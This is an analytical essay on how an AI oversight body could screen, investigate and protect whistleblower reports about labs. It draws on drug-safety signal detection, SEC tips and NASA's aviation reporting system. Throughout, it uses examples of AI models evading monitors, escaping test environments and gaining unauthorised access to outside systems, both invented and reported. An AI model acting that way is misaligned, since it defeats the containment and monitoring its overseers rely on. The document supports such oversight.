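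Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but send 25% of the complaints that it encouraged self-harm, so they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. Some of that could be because teenagers complain more readily. Dai and colleagues show that if a group makes at most *b* times as many reports per actual harm as the average user, its true risk relative to the average is at least the over-representation divided by *b*. If *b* is 1.5 here, teenagers face at least about 1.7 times the average risk. Unlike a PRR, this figure describes risk, but its accuracy depends on the assumed value of *b*.

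Dai and colleagues tested the method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions. It found groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm, using only a fraction of the data that researchers had originally used. It has not yet been tested on finding a group that nobody knew was being harmed. The data may also be hard to get. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, notes that there is no duty to report harmful chatbot incidents comparable to the one for medicines and medical devices, though several websites collect them. An oversight body would probably have to ask the companies for the complaints they receive.

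Public incident databases are large enough for the arithmetic. The AI Incident Database contained more than 1,800 incidents by November 2026, but it depends heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared its entries on self-driving cars with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while companies reported at least one collision every month. The two sources don't cover exactly the same crashes, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

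Disproportionality analysis compares shares rather than monthly totals, so uneven coverage distorts it mainly when journalists neglect some kinds of incident more than others. They probably do, since a crash involving a famous company is a better story than the same crash involving an obscure one. The analysis should also count incidents rather than news reports. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, self-driving cars account for about 6% of incidents but 11% of reports, because each crash attracts many articles. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links new reports to incidents already in the database, which would make counting incidents easier.

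The most promising data are the labs' own records. The tens of thousands of incidents that companies and outside researchers were investigating in September 2026 are too many to read one by one, and a lab can code them all the same way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. Public databases usually lack the most sensitive of this material, such as a model's written reasoning. With the labs' records, a reviewer could check every combination of model, tool and type of failure.

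The drug example would then apply almost unchanged. Suppose a lab has logged 20,000 incidents, 200 of which involve a new web-browsing tool. The model tried to get around a monitor in 20 of those 200 incidents, compared with 198 of the other 19,800. The PRR is again 10. But the lab can also look up how often its models used the tool, whereas a drug regulator usually can't look up how often people took a drug. If the models used the tool in 10,000 runs and didn't use it in 990,000, they tried to evade the monitor in 0.2% of runs with the tool and 0.02% of runs without it, so the rate really is ten times higher with the tool. If they used it in 100,000 runs, both rates are 0.02%, and the PRR is high only because the tool is involved in few other kinds of incident.

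An oversight body should therefore ask labs for the number of runs as well as the incidents, and use the PRR only to choose which combinations to check. It should also make sure the records include problems people noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. A lab that analysed only what its monitors caught would leave out such incidents.

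## False signals and missed signals: how often alarms prove right

A false signal is a report that turns out not to reflect a real problem. A missed signal is a report that the receiving body set aside even though the problem was real. Without better evidence, the body can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other, so it needs some idea of how often its alarms are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

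The available figures for European and American drug regulators start at different points in the process, so they don't show which regulator's signals are better. In 2025 the EMA closed 74% of the potential signals it examined without taking them further. The FDA took action on 78% of the resolved signals it had announced between 2008 and 2019.

### What people mean by a false report

People use "false" for at least four different situations, and any of them could apply to the invented message about a model that "keeps getting out of its test environment".

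| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The sender was dishonest | The sender made up the escapes to embarrass a manager |
| The sender made an honest mistake | An engineer saw the model contact an outside server and didn't know that the test allowed it |
| Nobody could substantiate the report | The lab deletes its logs after 30 days, so nobody can tell whether the model got out |
| Checking refuted the signal | Three engineers reported strange network traffic, and investigators traced it to a faulty backup program |

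Dishonesty and honest mistakes are about the sender, while the other two situations are about what investigators found. A liar can be right by accident, and a signal can be refuted even if every report behind it was accurate. The three engineers did see strange traffic, just as patients can fall ill after taking a drug that didn't cause their illness.

False-signal rates are hard to interpret when some reports can be neither confirmed nor refuted. Suppose a body closes 100 cases, confirming 30, refuting 20 and leaving 50 unsettled. Its false-signal rate is 20% if it counts all cases, 40% if it counts only the settled ones, and 70% if it treats every unconfirmed case as false. An oversight body for AI labs should expect many unsettled cases because it depends on records the labs keep.

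EMA also calls a signal "refuted" when the evidence merely fails to support it. An AI body would do better to reserve the word for claims that the evidence contradicts. If it tells an honest engineer that a report was false when the logs were missing, the engineer's colleagues will probably hear about it and may become less willing to report concerns.

### European signals, stage by stage

EMA reports what happened to the 1,201 potential signals that its staff examined in 2025.

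| Outcome | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74.4% |
| Kept under monitoring | 99 | 8.2% |
| Still open | 175 | 14.6% |
| Assessed by the expert committee | 33 | 2.7% |

The committee assessed 60 signals, including those from national regulators. It recommended new product information for 26 of them and routine monitoring for 12. One, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a wider review of the vaccine. The other 21 were still open at the end of the year. Of the 39 signals with an outcome, 27 (69%) led to action beyond routine monitoring.

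That year, 97% of EMA's potential signals never reached the committee, but most of the assessments the committee finished led to action. The committee assesses only the signals that pass earlier checks, so its success rate depends heavily on how much EMA's staff and the national regulators filter out first.

Staff also close some potential signals that reflect real problems, because the product information already lists the reaction.

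The yield was similarly low in the committee's first six years, from 2012. Citeline, a news service for the drug industry, reports 26,000 potential signals and 453 recommendations, a yield of about 1.7%. Just over half of the recommendations were for label changes.

Drug companies had an even lower yield when they sent signals to regulators as separate notifications. Between February 2018 and the end of 2025 they sent 61, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has since dropped the requirement to send them. Companies also report safety problems by other routes, such as their periodic safety reports, so the low yield doesn't show that they know little about their own products. An AI body should likewise be careful about judging what labs or insiders know by the yield of a single channel.

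### When the regulator marks its own work

A label change doesn't prove that a drug caused a reaction, though it is a convenient way to count confirmed signals. Regulators can list a reaction once a causal link is a reasonable possibility, because an extra line of text does little harm compared with an unexpected injury. Counting label changes also gives minor and serious reactions equal weight. Among EMA's 26 updates, eyelash growth with a lung-cancer drug counts as much as a dangerous loss of white blood cells with clozapine, an antipsychotic.

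Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, compared the FDA's decisions on potential safety signals with evidence from outside the agency. The FDA announced 603 such signals from its adverse event database between 2008 and 2019, and had resolved 413 of them by December 2021. It took no action on 91 of those. It acted on the other 322, nearly always by changing the label, and issued a public safety communication for 59.

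The 78% success rate excludes 190 unresolved signals. It would be 53% if none of those eventually led to action and 85% if all of them did. The FDA had resolved 93% of the 399 signals that were at least three years old. A new oversight body that published a confirmation rate after its first year would be counting only the cases that closed quickly.

Dhodapkar and colleagues then searched for independent research on the 82 signals announced in 2014 and 2015. The FDA had resolved 76 of these, and 57 of those had relevant published studies. At least one study supported the FDA's decision in only 17 of the 57 cases, or 30%. Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying drug safety in insurance claims and health records, had relevant assessments for four of the signals, and none supported the FDA's decision.

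About 78% of the FDA's signals look right when judged by the agency's own actions, and 30% when judged by outside research. The lower figure is probably too low, because about 70% of the publications the search found were case reports or small collections of them, which can't test whether a reaction is more common among people who take the drug. Signals often lack support because nobody did the right study. Dhodapkar and colleagues conclude that the FDA either relies on evidence it doesn't publish or needs to evaluate signals more thoroughly.

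Even a signal that leads to no action may describe a real event. The FDA's list of potential signals for January to March 2022 includes children's accidental exposure to Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women. By October 2025 the FDA had decided that no action was necessary. Some children may well have swallowed the tablets without this being a reason to change the label.

An AI oversight body should record whether a claim was true separately from whether anyone acted on it. It should also note who confirmed the claim, because a lab's admission, a third party's logs and the body's own opinion are very different kinds of confirmation.

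### A false alarm and a delay

In 1983 Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, because it faced many lawsuits from families who blamed the drug for birth defects. The memory of thalidomide made the suspicion easy to believe. But repeated studies found no increase in birth defects, and the FDA never concluded that the drug was unsafe. After sales stopped, more pregnant women needed hospital treatment for severe vomiting. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

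France made the opposite mistake with Mediator, a diabetes drug that many doctors prescribed for weight loss. In 1999 a cardiologist in Marseille reported a case of heart-valve damage. The drug was chemically related to fenfluramine, which had left the market two years earlier because it damaged heart valves, so even one report should have raised the estimated risk considerably. Regulators didn't withdraw Mediator until 2009, after Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, had collected more cases. Estimates of the deaths it caused range from about 500 to 2,000. In 2021 a Paris court convicted the manufacturer, Servier, and fined the French drug regulator for acting too slowly.

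It was right to investigate Bendectin. The studies did little damage, and the harm came from losing the drug. A proper investigation of Mediator in 1999 would have done far less harm than ten more years of sales did. Both cases suggest that a body should be quick to investigate and slower to impose a drastic remedy.

### Why awards per tip is not an accuracy rate

The closest existing comparison to an AI whistleblower office may be the tip line of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. It received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) states that the agency made awards to 47 people that year. That is about one award for every 530 tips, but this ratio alone doesn't show that nearly all the tips were worthless.

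An award requires much more than being right, so the conclusion doesn't follow. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the information must be original and provided voluntarily, and it must lead to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. An accurate tip about a $500,000 fraud earns nothing, and neither does an accurate tip that investigators never used. Cases also take years, so most people who received awards in 2024 must have sent their tips much earlier.

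The number of tips is just as misleading, because two people send a large share of them. The law firm Carlton Fields gives figures for 2023 and 2024, and the SEC's report gives them for 2025.

| Fiscal year | All tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2024 | about 25,000 | about 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

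The total rose by more than a third in 2024, though everyone else sent no more tips than before. In 2025 it rose by only 8%, while tips from everyone else increased by roughly a third. Anyone who looked only at the totals would have placed the surge in 2024 instead of 2025. One persistent sender could easily distort the totals in the same way at an AI body that expects a few hundred concerns a year, and an anonymous channel would make that sender harder to recognise.

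The share of award claims that succeed is also a poor measure of how accurate tips are. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, but people often claim a share of cases in which their tips played no part. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people that year. It says such claims use up resources and delay the review of better ones. One whistleblower who helped investigators understand complicated transactions and find witnesses won an award but received no money, because the SEC hadn't yet collected any.

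Award numbers can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of tips. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. It made 65 awards worth more than $158 million over the full fiscal year, up from 48 awards and $60 million the year before, as Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

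### How staffing limits the yield

The SEC can pursue only a limited number of tips, however accurate they are. It filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, according to its annual results announcement (2026). Of these, 113 followed from earlier convictions or rulings, and the other 235 were new cases. Even if each new case had started with a different tip, those tips would make up less than 2% of the 15,000 that people other than the two prolific senders submitted in 2025.

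The SEC has also lost many of the people who do this work. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that 871 employees, or about 18% of the workforce, left in fiscal 2025. The enforcement division, which began that year with 1,305 staff, also lost about 18%. GAO interviewed 61 employees across the agency, and 33 said that those who left had taken unique knowledge or expertise with them. The sample wasn't representative, but the concern is plausible, since judging a tip with few details depends on having seen many others. The enforcement division has since hired lawyers, accountants, technologists and data specialists.

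An understaffed body will confirm fewer reports, so the public may wrongly conclude that the reports were bad. Insiders may conclude the same and stop sending them. Beri and Baker argue that an AI whistleblower office needs enough staff and money to sift its tips because handling them well attracts more. Their 30 cases include only whistleblowers who succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how many tips turn out to be wrong.

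Two other regulators classify insiders' reports in ways that suit an AI body better than counting awards. When the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) closes a report about a financial firm, it records whether the report led to significant action, led to a milder step, informed its work, or didn't indicate harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines each concern in an allegation and tells the sender whether the agency could substantiate it. The NRC's approach may be the closer model, because nuclear workers, like AI insiders, often report hazardous conditions before anyone is hurt. But neither set of categories measures accuracy directly, because a report that informed the FCA's work could be false, and a concern that the NRC couldn't substantiate could be real.

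### Four hundred concerns a year

No AI oversight body has published the outcomes needed to calculate an error rate, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a body receives 400 concerns a year, of which 20 are real. Its staff read each one and decide whether to open a preliminary inquiry, which might mean questioning the sender and asking the lab for a few documents. Suppose they open inquiries into 80% of the real concerns and 10% of the others.

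| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to an inquiry | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| Set aside | 4 | 342 | 346 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

Only 16 of the 54 inquiries, or 30%, find a real problem, even though the screen sets aside 90% of the unfounded concerns. Unfounded concerns outnumber real ones by 19 to one, so the 10% that pass lead to 38 needless inquiries. The screen is still useful, although a lab questioned in all 38 might disagree. A concern that passes is six times as likely to be real as the average concern, and only about 1% of those set aside are real.

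Whether this is a good screen depends on how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary inquiry. Suppose a miss does 50 times as much harm as the burden of a preliminary inquiry. An inquiry is then worth opening if the chance that the concern is real is above 1 in 50, or 2%. In general, the threshold is the burden of an inquiry divided by the harm of a miss. The invented message in the earlier example had a 24% chance of raising a real concern, or 18% if the sender never replied, and both are well above the threshold.

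The 2% threshold holds only if an inquiry always finds the problem when there is one and prevents the harm. If inquiries succeed only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4%.

The next table compares several screens, with effort measured in inquiries. Each looser screen passes everything the stricter ones do, plus some more.

| Screen | Inquiries | Real concerns missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
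| Strict: catches 50%, wrongly passes 2% | 18 | 10 | 518 |
| Original: catches 80%, wrongly passes 10% | 54 | 4 | 254 |
| Loose: catches 95%, wrongly passes 30% | 133 | 1 | 183 |
| None: every concern gets an inquiry | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The loose screen best balances needless inquiries against missed problems, although 86% of its inquiries find nothing. It opens 79 more inquiries than the original screen and catches three more real problems, so about 4% of the extra concerns are real, which is above the threshold. Dropping the screen altogether would add 267 inquiries to catch one more problem, or about 0.4%, which is well below the threshold.

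These results are sensitive to the cost of an inquiry. If an inquiry costs three times as much once the lab's time and the damage to trust are included, the threshold rises to 6%. The original screen then costs 362 and the loose one 449, so the stricter screen is better. Before choosing a screen, officials should check whether their preferred option is still best under other reasonable cost estimates.

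The harm from missing a real problem also varies between concerns. If the theft of a model's weights would be 1,000 times as bad as the burden of an inquiry, a 0.1% chance of theft is enough to justify one. If a misleading sentence in a company blog post would be only five times as bad, the body should require a 20% chance. A single threshold for every concern would spend too much time on trivial ones and too little on the worst. If the body has staff for only 54 inquiries, it should open those with the highest expected benefit and tell its funder how many other concerns cleared their thresholds.

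### Why costlier steps need stronger evidence

A 2% chance that a concern is right may justify a preliminary inquiry, but the same evidence can't justify shutting down a training run. This example keeps the cost of a miss at 50 and assumes that a broad demand for records costs ten times as much as a preliminary inquiry, and an order to halt training 40 times as much.

| Step | Cost | Chance needed |
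|---|---|---|
| Preliminary inquiry | 1 | 2% |
| Broad demand for records | 10 | 20% |
| Order to halt training | 40 | 80% |

The average concern that passed the original screen has a 30% chance of being real, which would justify the demand for records but not the halt. If a small inquiry then turns up evidence that is ten times as likely when the problem is real as when it isn't, the chance rises to about 81%. The inquiry could also turn up an innocent explanation, which would make the more disruptive steps unnecessary.

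The 80% figure is probably too high for a halt, because it counts the full loss from halting even when the danger is real. If stopping a dangerous run loses nothing of value, that loss counts only when the alarm is false, and the threshold falls to 40 / (40 + 50), or 44%. It falls further if the possible harm is worse or the halt is shorter. Fairly weak evidence of a catastrophic danger could therefore justify a short pause, but a long one would still need stronger evidence.

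### Who pays for a false alarm

The people at the lab who answer an inquiry are often the same engineers who run containment tests and monitor the models, so an unfounded concern takes time away from that work. A public accusation does more harm, since customers and investors may remember it after the body has withdrawn it. Rivals would also have a reason to encourage complaints if each one led to a public investigation.

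Staff can suffer even when the body never names anyone. When it demands unusual records, managers may try to guess who complained, and they may guess wrong. An engineer accused of hiding test results may spend months under suspicion before the body clears them. The person who reported in good faith may be blamed for the disruption, which would make the next person less willing to report.

Too many false alarms also change how people respond to real ones. If only about one in three inquiries finds anything, a lab's lawyers may come to treat them all as a nuisance, and the body's own staff may come to expect nothing. The body would limit the damage by keeping early inquiries private, closing unfounded ones quickly and telling the lab when it closes them. It should also explain in advance that most inquiries will find no problem, because otherwise each one looks like an accusation.

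Missed signals also damage trust, but the body may not learn of them for years. An insider whose accurate warning led nowhere will probably tell colleagues that reporting is pointless. In Beri and Baker's cases of ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. Whistleblowers often tried several times without success, so the body may get a second chance if it keeps the first report on file.

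The body can also check for real concerns it missed by opening inquiries into a random sample of those it set aside. In the example, a sample of 50 from the 346 would have only a 47% chance of including any of the four real ones. Finding none in one sample would therefore be weak evidence that the body had missed none, and it would need to combine samples from several years to estimate how many real concerns it misses.

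## A triage procedure for an AI oversight body

An oversight body needs a fixed routine for handling reports, because staff who improvise will treat similar reports differently and eventually repeat a detail that identifies a sender. No AI oversight body has published results from such a routine. The routine described here borrows from drug safety and aviation and adds a few steps that nobody seems to have tried.

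| Step | Closest precedent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short form that accepts "I do not know" | Drug reporting | Decades of use with doctors, none with AI insiders |
| Separate fields for what the sender saw, heard and inferred | Drug companies keep a doctor's words apart from their own evaluation | Untested in this form |
| Removing identifying detail | NASA's reporting system for pilots | Good record in aviation, untested on teams of four or five |
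| Linking related reports | Duplicate searches in drug databases | Software misses many matches |
| Three queues with deadlines | EMA's handling of drug signals | The deadlines are guesses |
| Rereading held reports | Drug signals that EMA keeps under monitoring | Untested on insiders' reports |
| Telling the sender what happened | The US nuclear regulator's replies to people who raise concerns | Doctors and whistleblowers complain when it is missing; no trial with AI insiders |
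| Published totals | The SEC's annual whistleblower reports | Readers easily misinterpret them |

### The form

Only the first of these questions should need an answer:

- What worries you?
- Which lab and which system does it concern?
- What did you see or read yourself?
- What did other people tell you, and how would they know?
- What do you conclude from this?
- Roughly when did it happen, and is it still going on?
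- About how many people could know what you have just told us?

The other six should each have two buttons, "I do not know" and "I would rather not say". Someone who doesn't know the date may not have been there. Someone who withholds it may be afraid that it will identify them, so staff can ask for the month instead of the day.

Insiders tend to mix what they saw, what they heard and what they concluded in one sentence. Separate fields for these help because each requires a different check. Logs can confirm what the sender saw, but checking a rumour requires a witness, and a conclusion can be wrong even when every observation behind it is right. People may not sort their own statements reliably, which the body could test by giving 20 volunteers the same written scenario and comparing how they fill in the fields.

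To protect the sender, staff ask how many people know the information. If only four people do, almost any use of it risks identifying the sender.

Before people type anything, the web page should warn them not to use a work computer or attach company files. It should also explain when the body would pass on a name without permission. NASA tells pilots in advance that it forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the relevant agencies with the reporter's identity attached. An AI body could disclose names only when there is an immediate threat to life. After submitting a report, the sender receives a passphrase for a two-way inbox.

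### Sealing the original and linking reports

One or two named officers should keep the original report. Everyone else works from a copy that an officer has rewritten in neutral language, without names, job titles, exact times, file names or the sender's favourite phrases. Details that seem harmless separately can identify the sender in combination. Thirty people may know a model's name and 12 may have attended a meeting about it, but perhaps only three did both. As a rough rule, any detail or combination that fewer than 20 people could know should stay sealed until an investigator explains why the case needs it.

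Once follow-up is over, the officers should delete any names and other details they no longer need, so that a court can't demand them and an intruder can't steal them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) collects the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks on AI agents. Some worried that reports would leak or that attackers would target the reporting system itself.

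The officers who hold the originals should also link related reports, since the rewriting may have removed the detail that connects them. They should record whether linked reports describe the same event, come from the same source, or describe similar events at different labs.

### Three queues

Two officials separately read each new report and choose a queue for it. If they disagree, the report goes into the more urgent queue until they have talked it through.

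| Queue | Entry rule | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | The claim is on the always-review list, harm could continue or evidence could disappear within days, and the body knows whom to contact | Decision the same working day, first contact within two days |
| Inquire | The concern passes the threshold for a preliminary inquiry, and at least one safe check is available | Questions to the sender within two working days, first check within 30 days, outcome or a written reason for delay within 90 |
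| Hold and watch | Everything else, including most forecasts and complaints about leadership | Acknowledgement within seven days, rereading after 90 days and then every six months for three years |

"Act now" means making contact quickly, for example with the owner of a system that a model may have entered. Accusing someone or halting a training run needs much stronger evidence. The 90-day limit on inquiries matches what one lab already promises its staff in an internal policy.

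Staff should first reread a held report before the lab deletes the relevant logs. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, and that this period may end before anyone recognises a slow-moving attack. If staff reread the report after 90 days, they still have time to request logs that a lab will delete after 180. Ongoing wrongdoing lasted roughly three years in Beri and Baker's whistleblower cases.

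Rereading held reports is useful because new evidence arrives. Suppose a report leaves a claim with a 1.8% chance of being true, just below a 2% threshold. A second, independent report that is six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise that chance to about 10%. Staff should also reread held reports when a lab discloses an incident or releases a model that the reports mention. The person who rereads a report shouldn't be someone who helped set it aside.

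### Replies and published totals

Staff should tell the sender when they have read the report, when they move it to another queue and when they close the file. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, whistleblowers in one journalist's experience usually go to the press only as a last resort, after raising a concern informally, often more than once, and then trying an official channel. A body that never replies will probably lose some of its best sources to the press.

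Before each check, the officer should describe the plan to the sender through the inbox and allow a few days for objections. Replies should report progress but not findings, because the sender might be a rival trying to learn what the body knows about a lab. A file can close as confirmed, contradicted or undetermined.

Published totals can expose people even without names. If the body announced that lab A had produced 14 reports by March and 15 by June, managers would know that one person had written in that spring, and might remember who had been complaining. A reader who has the total for five labs and separate figures for four of them can also work out the fifth. The body should publish figures once a year, for all labs together, and group any category with fewer than ten reports into a larger one. It should include how many reports entered each queue, how files closed and how often staff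 met the deadlines. Transformer reports that Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wants labs to publish similar statistics about their internal channels.

### Checking a claim without exposing its source

The safest check leaves out the lab. If a model may have reached a website, the body can ask the site's owner to report all unusual automated traffic over a month, so that the request doesn't single out one day.

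When the body needs an answer from the lab, it should ask every lab the same question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent. That pilot assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. However, the four companies took part voluntarily, and no insider's report prompted the pilot.

Asking every lab protects a sender only if the body also asks when nobody has reported anything. Suppose managers think there is a 5% chance in any quarter that an employee has reported a containment problem. Suppose they also think the body always asks about containment after such a report. The table shows how likely they should think a report is once the body asks.

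| How often the body asks without a report | Chance that someone reported |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| One quarter in five | 21% |
| Every other quarter | 10% |
| Every quarter | 5% |

The body should ask a fixed set of questions about the most serious hazards every quarter, rather than rely on clever timing, so that managers can't infer from a question that an insider has raised a concern. It should write the questions in its own words, because a lab can identify a source by giving employees slightly different versions of a document and seeing which version comes back. It should never lie about why it is asking. If it always declines to give reasons, managers learn nothing when it declines.

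A lab can answer honestly and still be wrong because it has missed a problem. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in one of its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. Routine inspections can catch some of these problems. Inspectors should arrive with a list of perhaps ten topics, most of them standard or chosen at random, and shouldn't know which one came from an insider's report.

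Requests for logs should also cover more than the suspicious event, such as every containment test over three months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how useful a broad request can be. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had an AI model review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fourth incident came to light without a whistleblower, so nobody was put at risk.

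Few public bodies could read 481 million transcripts, but an oversight body could ask the lab how it searched them. It could also plant a few known examples to see whether the search finds them, and read a random sample of the transcripts the search filtered out.

### What outside reviewers saw at Anthropic

Reviewers who already work inside a lab can look into a claim without a formal request. METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what they might find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, compared the company's reasoning with non-public material. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't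 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If an employee had anonymously complained of weak monitoring that summer, the review would have supported the complaint without anyone mentioning it.

However, Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to the internal version of the risk report, so they relied on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

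The terms have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

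Two METR publications from 5 November show how deeper access helps evaluators and how redaction limits what they can publish. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

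A public body should want the same access, but its reviewers should also be able to give it unredacted evidence in confidence. They should assume that the lab can see what they open, since METR's team uses equipment that Anthropic supplied. A reviewer who searches for one incident on one date could expose a source.

### The invented message, with a reply and without one

The message reads: "The new internal model keeps getting out of its test environment and leadership plays it down." The sender has answered only the first question on the form, so an officer divides the text. The officer files the remark about leadership, which is probably an inference, separately and leaves the claim about escapes unsorted until the sender explains its basis. The message identifies no one, and a search finds no related reports. Repeated escapes may belong on the always-review list, but the body doesn't know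 which lab to contact, so both officials choose "inquire". That afternoon they leave a reply in the inbox asking which lab it is, how the sender knows, and roughly when the last escape happened.

Suppose the sender replies four days later that the lab is lab A. The sender read the logs of two October escapes in which the model reached a public code-hosting site, and heard about a third from a colleague. About 30 people can open those logs. An executive decided at a meeting of six people not to treat the escapes as incidents.

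The claim about the escapes now moves to "act now". The officer seals the detail about the meeting and describes the planned checks to the sender, who has no objection. The body then asks the code-hosting site for records of unusual automated traffic from any AI company in October, and the site finds a connection that fits one of the escapes. If such a record is 50 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the estimate rises from 24%, based on the message alone, to about 94%.

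In December the body sends every lab its usual quarterly question about containment, and lab A lists one escape. The body then requests three months of containment logs from lab A and two other labs chosen at random. The logs show both October escapes, but the third reported escape was a connection that the test allowed. The body closes the file as confirmed for two events and contradicted for one, and tells the sender that it has finished checking and that their main concern was justified.

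The complaint about leadership takes longer. At the next routine inspection, the inspectors ask for every decision from the past six months about whether to open an incident. The minutes show that the executive ordered a fix but postponed it for three weeks to meet a deadline. One reviewer thinks the executive played down the problem, while another thinks the delay was an ordinary judgement about priorities. The oversight body closes the file as undetermined, but the lab still has to explain why it listed only one escape.

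Suppose the sender never returns. The officer tries once more after a week and gives up after two weeks. The estimate has fallen to 18%, which still justifies a low-effort check, but the only safe one is the quarterly question. Every lab answers that no model has escaped. If a lab with this problem would admit it 60% of the time, the estimate drops to about 8%.

That is above the threshold for an inquiry, but the body has no lab, date or system to look up, so the report goes to "hold and watch". At the 90-day rereading, staff add containment logs to the next inspection of each lab. A later report about escapes from a test environment would move the file back to "inquire". If no further evidence appears within three years, staff close the file as undetermined. They also keep the remark about leadership on file but don't investigate it.

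### An enforcement office or a protected learning system

The procedure so far suits an office that can demand records and pursue labs. Aviation has a different kind of system, which grew out of a failure to share a warning. AVweb's *ASRS* describes how a United Airlines crew reported a misleading approach procedure to their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the warning to other airlines. A TWA jet later crashed after its crew made the same mistake. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme and asked NASA to run it.

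Under the rules in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can send NASA a report of an actual or potential safety problem. A detachable strip on the form identifies the reporter. NASA's analysts can use it to call the reporter with questions, then they time-stamp it and return it as proof of filing. They keep no copy unless the report describes an accident or a crime. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved, normally within 72 hours according to FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

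The regulator also promises not to use these reports, or anything derived from them, to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal a lack of competence;
- the person has had no FAA enforcement finding in the previous five years;
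- the person reported within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

These terms reward a pilot for admitting a mistake. An AI insider usually reports someone else's decision and fears an employer more than a regulator, so a waiver of government penalties would help them little. The waiver would be more useful to an engineer who had misconfigured a sandbox, or to a lab that wanted to disclose a near miss.

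| | Enforcement office | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether a particular lab did something dangerous or unlawful | Find failures that recur and warn everyone |
| Host | An authority that can demand records | A neutral body that can't punish anyone |
| What the reporter gets | Protection from the employer | Confidentiality and a limited waiver of penalties |
| Identifying detail | Sealed until the case closes | Deleted within days |
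| Main weakness | People hide their own mistakes | It can't make a lab do anything |

One office would struggle both to learn from reports and to investigate them. Names and dates can be deleted from reports used to find patterns, but an investigator needs the date to find the right log. People would also hesitate to confess to an office that might sue their employer. Two organisations would be better, with a rule like the FAA's that the enforcement office may not use reports made to the learning system. The enforcement office could still investigate a reported event if it learned of the event from another source.

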